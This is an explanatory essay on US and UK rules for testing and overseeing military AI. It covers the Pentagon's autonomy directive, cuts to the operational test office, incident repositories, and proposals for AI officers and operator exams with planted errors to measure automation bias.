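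The directive requires tests of any AI inside a weapon it covers, so NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* was too sweeping when it reported that the directive does not cover the use of AI or specific protocols for testing it. The directive does not require such tests for AI used in decision support, where a person's response to the software matters most.

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The directive exempts supervised systems that defend bases against sudden or massed attacks from this review, but they must still pass the tests. The exemption would probably cover Patriot's automatic mode. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need. The 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver, according to the Congressional Research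 Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

The White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, a deadline that fell in early September 2026. No revised text appears to be public as of early December. The memorandum also ordered standard methods for testing AI, a training curriculum and, if there is money for it, an AI test range. It did not require the update to cover decision-support systems, although the Pentagon could include them.

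Better rules will achieve little without people to apply them. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Pentagon cut its operational test office in 2025 and, in its latest budget request, proposed reducing the office's funding by two-thirds. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would make the same office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions. With a third of its budget, the office would struggle to run trials with hundreds of operators.

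Pentagon officials acknowledged in an October report by a congressional watchdog that AI projects did not always closely follow the department's own guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The projects included weapons for recognising targets.

Britain's JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI, is broader because it applies to AI across defence, not only to weapons. It therefore covers decision-support systems, but a commander cannot learn from general requirements for dependable AI alone how often tired operators will follow a wrong label.

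### AI officers and incident reports

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed that military units appoint Responsible AI Officers, modelled on existing safety officers. These officers would spread knowledge about AI systems, document flaws and users' mistakes, and report incidents to a higher authority. CSET also proposed that operators involved in lethal operations pass qualifying exams, and that units using decision-support systems undergo regular certification.

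Rosen and Anderson-Samways would go further and name one person in the chain of command as accountable for each engagement in which AI helped to generate the target or recommend force. They also want operators to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage. Naming someone could encourage checking, but could also encourage that person to hide mistakes. Without enough analysts, the review requirement may lead operators to sign off on more reviews without doing any more checking.

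The Senate committee's draft bill would create a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Patriot crews reported close calls in 1991 without result, so a central record would be useful if someone were required to act on it. Congress had not settled the bill by 22 October 2026, when the Center for American Progress urged it to include strong safeguards in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. Law360's *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* reports that Democratic lawmakers are also concerned that weak governance may have led to faulty AI-assisted operations.

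A repository of failures, like the record of the Patriot shootdowns, would not be enough to calculate a failure rate. It would also miss the errors that users don't notice, so a unit with strong automation bias might report very few and appear safe. A unit that reports many may be better at catching them, and punishing it would discourage other units from reporting.

The examinations CSET proposes could supply some of the missing figures at little cost. If 200 operators took one twice a year, with five planted errors each time, the force would collect 2,000 wrong-advice trials annually from the people who use the system. Operators are likely to be more alert in an examination than on an ordinary shift, so the results would probably underestimate how much wrong advice they follow at work. The force could check the size of this underestimate by also planting a few errors, without warning, in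 routine training.
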